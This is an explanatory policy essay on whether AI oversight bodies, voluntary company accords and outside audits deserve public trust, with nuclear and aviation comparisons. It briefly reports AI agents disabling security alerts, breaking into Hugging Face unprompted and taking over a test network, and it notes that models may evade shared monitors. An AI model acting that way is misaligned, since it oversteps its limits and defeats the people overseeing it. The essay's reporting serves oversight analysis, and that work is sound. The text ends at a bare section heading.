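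AISI's harder tests also soon became too easy. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and found that two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, where an older model had failed every time. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last much longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, and that an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could defeat a well-defended company. But once every run succeeds, the test can no longer measure how much more a model could do.

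AI companies now use AI to build AI, which could shorten the time for checking each model. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so authorities may learn about new capabilities late. Inc. Russia reports that AISI raised this problem in its letter but acknowledged uncertainty. Shortages of computing power or data could slow progress, and many of the figures are the developers' own estimates.

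### Can near misses fill the gap?

Small failures happen much more often than catastrophes, so they can supply some of the missing track record. AISI treated the Mythos 5 attack as serious even though it caused no real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of them after tightening controls on internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing the tests' design (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI has published smaller cases, including one in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent switched off security alerts.

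The yearly risk of a catastrophe is roughly the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that each one becomes a catastrophe. With 20 near misses a year, the risk is 2% if that chance is 1 in 1,000, and 0.02% if it is 1 in 100,000. Aviation regulators can estimate the chance from decades of incidents and accidents, but nobody knows it even roughly for AI. Near misses are very useful for learning how safeguards fail, but they don't show how close a failure came to disaster.

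Someone also has to notice the incidents. In those that came to light in the summer of 2026, including the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. A drop in reported incidents could therefore mean that models behave better or that people are missing more of them. All of the 2026 incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are little help in judging whether safeguards against biological weapons work.

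### Judging how an overseer works

We can also judge an overseer by its procedures, without waiting for results. AISI named the changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests, and people can ask whether it made them. In the *Challenger* case, the faulty process was visible the night before the launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely, and their managers at first agreed. After NASA officials objected, the managers overruled the engineers. Price concludes that good institutions protect experts who bring unwelcome news. Even people who can't follow the engineering can ask whether the safety staff have the power to stop a launch.

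This reply carries over to AI fairly well for detecting bad overseers, since one that ignores its own test results doesn't deserve trust, whatever the true risk is. It works less well for identifying good ones, because following a procedure justifies trust only to the extent that the procedure produces good results. Pilots' checklists have a long safety record, but many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), so an overseer could follow every step conscientiously and still miss the danger.

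### Adding up small failures

Nuclear and aviation regulators estimate the chance of a meltdown or crash by working out which parts would have to fail together, testing those parts, and combining the results. Suppose an accident happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. By the formula above, confirming that a single safeguard fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. About 900 trials across the three safeguards can therefore support the one-in-a-million figure, which would take about three million trials of the whole system to confirm directly.

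The calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a flood, disables all three 1 time in 1,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher than calculated. AI has several plausible shared causes of failure. When one AI system monitors another, both may have the same blind spots. Unlike a broken valve, a capable model that is working against its safeguards may also search for a way past all of them. Developers also can't divide a model into components with known failure rates, and they replace each model before it has much of a track record.

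The method is more useful where a model would have to get past people and physical equipment to cause harm. For example, engineers can test whether a power grid keeps running after they disconnect an AI agent, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The method is weakest for loss of control, where the safeguards would have to work against the system itself. Even in established fields, risk estimates depend on who calculates them, as NASA's two estimates show.

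### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Some critics think overseers shouldn't plan around catastrophes at all. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* article from the same summer that called the danger purely hypothetical. The editorial also argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. If the critics are right, an overseer could win public trust by guarding against imaginary dangers while neglecting biased or faulty systems that are hurting people now.

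Price replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about 1 serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. On this view, critics who call the danger hypothetical still have to show that it is extremely unlikely.

Taken alone, this principle would justify preparing for more disasters than any government can handle, because people can imagine any number of them with a 1 in 10 million chance. Price's answer is partly to listen to experts, which narrows the list but doesn't rank the risks that remain. The critics' case has also weakened since 2023, because AI agents have now attacked real organisations without being instructed to, but people can still reasonably disagree about how much money and attention the worst scenarios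 deserve. Price wants overseers to deal with present and future risks together, and some measures, such as faster detection of misbehaving agents, help with both. Faster detection would be worth paying for even if the critics were right about extinction.

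## Are the government bodies that oversee AI competent, empowered and independent?

It is unclear which US official is responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. The US has a small testing centre that cannot give companies orders, and a presidential task force that is still working out what the government's role should be. Britain has a much better funded testing institute, but developers can refuse it access. The European Union's regulator has strong legal powers, but has had them only since August 2026.

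### Who is in charge in the United States?

The testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Reporters often still call it CAISI.

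According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, CAISI's scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and study whether hostile actors could use them to develop chemical or biological weapons. The companies take part voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it could warn the developer and its own superiors but could not forbid the release.

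Other parts of the government have more leverage. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. So the government may well be able to stop a release. But an informal veto has no published standard, so outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

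CAISI also has a small budget. It received only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill to make it permanent would provide $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, agreed that it needs more and said the experts it wants could easily earn more in the private sector.

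CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned three months later. Since then Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has run CAISI alongside his main job.

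The US centre for AI safety (CAISI) has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites two former officials who say CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees will alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen at once, and the public has little chance of finding out while the research stays unpublished.

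The Super Intelligence Force is newer and much more senior. Trump announced it in early October 2026, days after he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and decide the federal government's role. Its report is therefore due in early February 2027.

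Clayton is not an AI researcher, but he has experience policing an industry. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions. The Force has much weaker tools than the Commission. It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the accord behind that deadline is voluntary, and as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

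### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It is probably the most competent government tester of AI models. It publishes results that are inconvenient for both the companies and its own ministers, including an account of how one of its tests led to an attack on a real software project.

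AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. Developers give it access voluntarily, so one that disliked a report could refuse access next time. Its parent department also seeks partnerships with AI companies. In February 2025, the government announced the institute's current name and, on the same day, a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. AISI has been frank since then, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but no law requires a future government to tolerate unwelcome findings.

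The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order them to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These formal powers are far stronger than those of CAISI or AISI.

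Those powers are only four months old, so there is hardly any record of how the Commission uses them. The Commission tends to enforce digital law slowly. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on the safety of advanced models. The office is also responsible for promoting European AI. Most frontier developers are American, which gives the Commission less reason to protect them but exposes it to pressure from the US government.

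China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch and can order them offline. It has more practical power over developers than any Western body, but it is also an organ of the Communist Party. Its rules for generative AI largely control the content that systems produce, though official Chinese guidance now also covers the risk of losing control of AI. A Chinese citizen who suspected the regulator of ignoring that risk would find it hard to say so publicly, let alone sue it.

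| Body | Main job | Power over developers | Resources | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Testing models | None of its own | $10 million a year; no permanent director | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinating federal policy | Persuasion, under a voluntary accord | Led by officials with other full-time jobs | The president and his chief of staff |
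| AISI (UK) | Testing models and researching safeguards | None of its own | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | A government department |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models | Demands for documents, tests, corrective orders, withdrawal, fines | About 125 staff in 2025 | The European Commission |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Controlling online content and services | Assessment before launch; orders to suspend services | National agency with local branches | The state and the Communist Party |

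No body in the table is competent, empowered and independent all at once. AISI comes closest on competence, and the AI Office has the clearest legal powers.

### Why a regulator might not do its job

Even an overseer with enough staff and power might neglect its work, because enforcing rules is costly and most of the harm from not enforcing them falls on other people. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between users, developers and regulators. Players tend to copy more successful members of their own group, so the model does not assume that anyone is perfectly rational.

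In each round, one player from each group makes a choice. The user decides whether to trust an AI system and use it. The developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them. The table shows what each player gets when the user trusts the system.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b | s − k | r − e |
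| Complies | Does not enforce | b | s − k | r |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces | εb | s − u | r − e − v |
| Breaks the rules | Does not enforce | εb | s | r |

The user gains b from a safe system and εb from an unsafe one, where ε (epsilon) is a fraction that can be negative if the system does harm. The developer earns s from sales, pays k to make the system safe, and loses u if the regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding r, pays e to enforce the rules, and pays a further v each time it punishes someone. If the user doesn't use the system, there is no benefit, sale or funding, but a developer that complied has still spent k and a regulator that enforced has still spent e.

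Let x be the share of users who trust AI and y the share of developers who comply. Compared with doing nothing, a regulator that enforces the rules gains on average

−e − x(1 − y)v

A regulator's average gain from enforcing the rules is always negative, so regulators drift towards doing nothing. Harsher punishments don't help, because the size of the punishment, u, does not appear in the formula for that gain. A developer's average gain from complying is uxz − k, where z is the share of regulators that enforce. Once z falls to zero, complying only loses them k, so developers stop. Users then abandon AI if unsafe systems are worse for them than no AI (ε is negative), but keep using it if those systems still have some value to them (ε is positive).

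Alalawi and colleagues examine two ways out. One is for the government to pay regulators a reward, q, for each offender they catch, which changes the gain from enforcing to

−e + x(1 − y)(q − v)

Suppose that e is 1, v is 0.5, q is 4.5 and every user trusts AI. Regulators then benefit from enforcement only while more than a quarter of developers are breaking the rules, so they slacken again once compliance rises above three quarters. Rewards can therefore support only some safe development and some trust, provided the AI isn't too risky for users.

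The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses funding, because these users avoid the systems it oversees. When every developer complies, the regulator's gain from enforcing is rx − e, where r is the funding at stake, x is the share of users who behave this way, and e is the cost of enforcement. If r is 4 and e is 1, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as x is more than a quarter, even though there are no violations to catch. The remedy fails if enforcement costs too much compared with the funding at stake.

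The bleak baseline result depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator gets the same funding however badly it works. Real officials may also be motivated by professional pride or fear of a public inquiry. But the assumption is fairly realistic where nobody can see the regulator's work. The model also explains how blind trust can do harm, because a regulator that people trust whatever it does has one less reason to do its job.

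Conditional trust is harder to practise with catastrophic risks, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe, whereas a user in the game who doesn't trust the regulator can opt out unharmed. The regulators' reputations in the game are also public and accurate, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Voters could partly fill the role that users have in the model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But a vote is an imprecise way to reward a testing centre that few voters have heard of.

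### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company with billions at stake will fight over every clause of a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake in most rules to read them.

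A company can capture its regulator without bribery. Inspectors who depend on the company for information may gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable, and may hope to work there one day. AI overseers are particularly vulnerable because a handful of developers have the best models and employ many of the people who understand them. Barring CAISI from hiring any of those people would make it even harder for the agency to recruit.

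The danger is greater when one body has to both promote an industry and police it. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. By the early 1970s, critics were saying that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. At public hearings in 1972, experts from within the nuclear programme questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

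The break-up didn't immediately solve the problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of its staff had come from the old commission and kept working as they had there.

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The parliament's independent commission on the accident, which reported in 2012, called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at the plant. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the regulators did not require it to. The commission found that TEPCO,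 which had more expertise than the regulators, used its influence to resist or delay new rules. Japan set up a separate nuclear regulator later in 2012.

Most of the Western AI bodies are also tied in some way to promoting industry. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and Trump wants the Super Intelligence Force both to keep America in the lead and to protect the public. The EU AI Office supports European AI companies, and AISI's parent department is responsible for growing Britain's technology sector. The nuclear cases show why the public shouldn't take reassurances at face value when they come from a body that both promotes and oversees an industry, especially if a warning would embarrass the part that does the promoting. The cases don't show, however, that such bodies always fail.

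A legislature can instruct a regulator to consider the benefits lost to regulation without also asking it to promote the technology. Concern about those lost benefits is a reasonable argument for combining the two jobs, since a regulator that is blamed only for accidents may become too cautious. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of making reactors needlessly slow and expensive to build, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator that delayed a useful medical model for a year could likewise cause deaths that go unnoticed.

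### Donations, contracts and the Pentagon

People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave it $25 million (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026), two and a half times what the government spends on CAISI in a year.

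A president whose allies receive millions from the industry has something to gain by going easy on it, whether or not he does, and that makes the overseers who answer to him less independent. The donations don't prove that anyone bought a favour, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and Trump has his own reasons for favouring light regulation, including the stock market and competition with China.

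House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions about a suspected smuggler of Nvidia's chips. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise. But CAISI is part of the department, so doubts about Lutnick's impartiality also affect how people see CAISI's findings.

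Governments also buy AI products. As big customers, they can write safety requirements into contracts and learn a lot about a product by using it, but they also want it to be capable, available and free of awkward restrictions. An official who depends on a company's model every day may be reluctant to announce that it is unsafe. When Trump's aides launched an AI tool for government services in September, the event programme listed Google, SpaceX and Meta among the sponsors.

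The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a government's interests as a customer conflicting with restrictions on AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

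The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk, since a military can't safely depend on a tool that its maker might alter. Defenders of the Pentagon add that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use what they buy. This is a serious argument, though many critics of AI companies would find it stronger if Anthropic had wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking up about dangerous uses. If so, other developers have learned that they can lose government business by objecting to a government plan.

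Each side has won in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

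The dispute also makes CAISI's work harder to trust. The government that tests Anthropic's models has called the company a security risk and forced out a CAISI director who used to work for Anthropic. If CAISI reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, some people would suspect a grudge. If it cleared an OpenAI model, some would suspect that the Brockmans' donation had influenced the result. Even if the scientists had done excellent work in both cases, they would find it hard to convince anyone without published evidence.

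### Three proposals for a new US regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version that she and Obernolte introduced in July would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of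 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Trahan has since revised the proposal to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would leave the testing to independent organisations, as FRONTIER does.

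Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of model development, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs says the aim is to ensure that Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

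Any of the three would make it much clearer who is in charge and give that body real power, but would do less to make it independent. The regulator would belong to a department that promotes business, and under SAFE the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would hold the power to block a release. Some other US regulators are more independent. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, serve fixed terms, though presidents have increasingly challenged such protections.

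The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private organisations because nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe, and a market for testing would attract money and talent to the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a testing requirement will be weak if CAISI lacks the capacity to carry it out.

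Another bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it also means that an agency without enough capacity would let models through without finishing its reviews.

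### The case against a new regulator

Opponents can fairly say that a new regulator would be slow. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Congress is slow too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee cleared eleven AI bills in July 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues in a statement from Capitol Releases that writing perfect, permanent rules won't work because the technology changes too fast.

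Hastily written rules can also fail to cover the problem that prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A regulator that can update its own standards would handle this problem better than a fixed statute, but that flexibility gives companies more to lobby for.

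Lobbying is central to the fear that AI companies will capture their regulators. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies will try to shape whatever Congress does, and sometimes their suggestions are good. The risk of capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, by requiring it to publish its findings and limiting staff moves between it and the industry. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because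 companies would then police themselves.

Some argue against rules on the grounds that they would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Amodei also thinks it essential that authoritarian states don't build advanced AI first. How much a review would slow a company depends on whether the company may use the new model internally while it waits. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and each review takes two months. If it can use the new model internally during the review, it can start on the next generation and loses two months of sales but little speed. If it needs approval before using the model to build its successor, each generation takes eight months and progress is 25% slower.

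A slowdown of that size might matter in a close race, and SAFE would allow one because its tests come before internal use. A slowdown might also keep humans in control, which is why Amodei supports a possible 60- to 90-day wait before companies use powerful models to build more advanced ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how far ahead the US is, which depends on decisions unrelated to safety reviews, such as chip exports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

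Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats will hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

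## Do company commitments and outside audits give good reason for trust?

Company promises alone give the public little reason for trust, because a company usually faces no penalty for breaking them. An outside audit can give a much better reason, provided the auditor sees enough, can publish bad news and doesn't depend on the company for its income. The audits now starting at the big US developers only partly meet these conditions.

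### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, are not on the list.

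Most of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
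- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls and monitoring work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't name any auditors, set their qualifications, specify what they should test or define "independent". Companies don't have to publish the audit results, and the accord doesn't require a board committee that learns of a serious problem to delay a release. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant, keep the report secret and announce that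 it had passed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published what they agreed in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

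These dates at least let outsiders ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to be in place a month before the standards are. Those standards are "internal", so each company may write the rules that its own auditor checks compliance with.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

Trump mainly argues that the companies have too much to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also insists that more regulation would hinder the US in its competition with China (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

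Another argument for the accord doesn't rely on the companies' good intentions. As National Law Review explains, developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. A general duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may last longer. The accord says that turning its steps into law over time may make sense, so it could serve as a trial run for legislation.

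The argument that companies have too much to lose works well for ordinary failures but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and would earn $5 billion by releasing a model. The release also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so the release looks worthwhile to the company. But the expected damage to everyone is $10 billion, twice what the company gains.

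Critics quoted by CNBC (2026) compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her article's subtitle, "Who audits the AI auditors?", is a good question, even though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain if auditors needed accreditation.

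Some people in the administration have doubted the auditors for a different reason. Many safety assessors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. According to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, those ties had threatened to make outside assessment unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An assessor who already expects AI to kill everyone may well read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while one who hopes for another contract may read it as reassuring.

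### Why peer pressure worked for nuclear power

Companies in at least one dangerous industry have policed each other with some success. US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants. The team grades the plant, and the chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses those whose plants did worst.

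Safety did improve. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The companies pressured each other mainly because they shared a reputation, which the political scientist Joseph Rees described in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so the best operators had a strong reason to press the worst ones to improve.

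The companies also faced financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

Peer pressure also needed the backing of a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

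AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since the incidents of summer 2026 made people more worried about AI in general, not only about OpenAI. But they compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators hardly did in the 1980s, when most were local monopolies. An AI company may therefore welcome a rival's scandal, and it has more to lose than a nuclear operator did by letting a rival's engineers inspect its work. AI has no industry insurer comparable to the nuclear one, and no US regulator has clear legal authority to shut down a developer that ignores its peers.

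Even if AI companies copied INPO perfectly, the public would still have trouble knowing whether it worked. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank and can make the industry safer, but leaves outsiders with little evidence to check. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the regulator had missed it.

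### What an outside assessor needs

Audits can supply that evidence if the auditor has access, expertise, freedom to publish, and pay that doesn't depend on the result.

An assessor who can only use a finished model may learn what it does in a few thousand tests, but not whether training rewarded it for deceiving people or whether staff ignored an alarm. METR says assessors of unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

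Expertise is scarce. METR, one of the best-known assessors, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Outside testers can also cause the problems they are looking for. According to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

An auditor's freedom to publish matters because a company that can suppress bad reports will release only good ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence has to include financial independence. He asked whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will stop getting work.

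### OpenAI's four assessors

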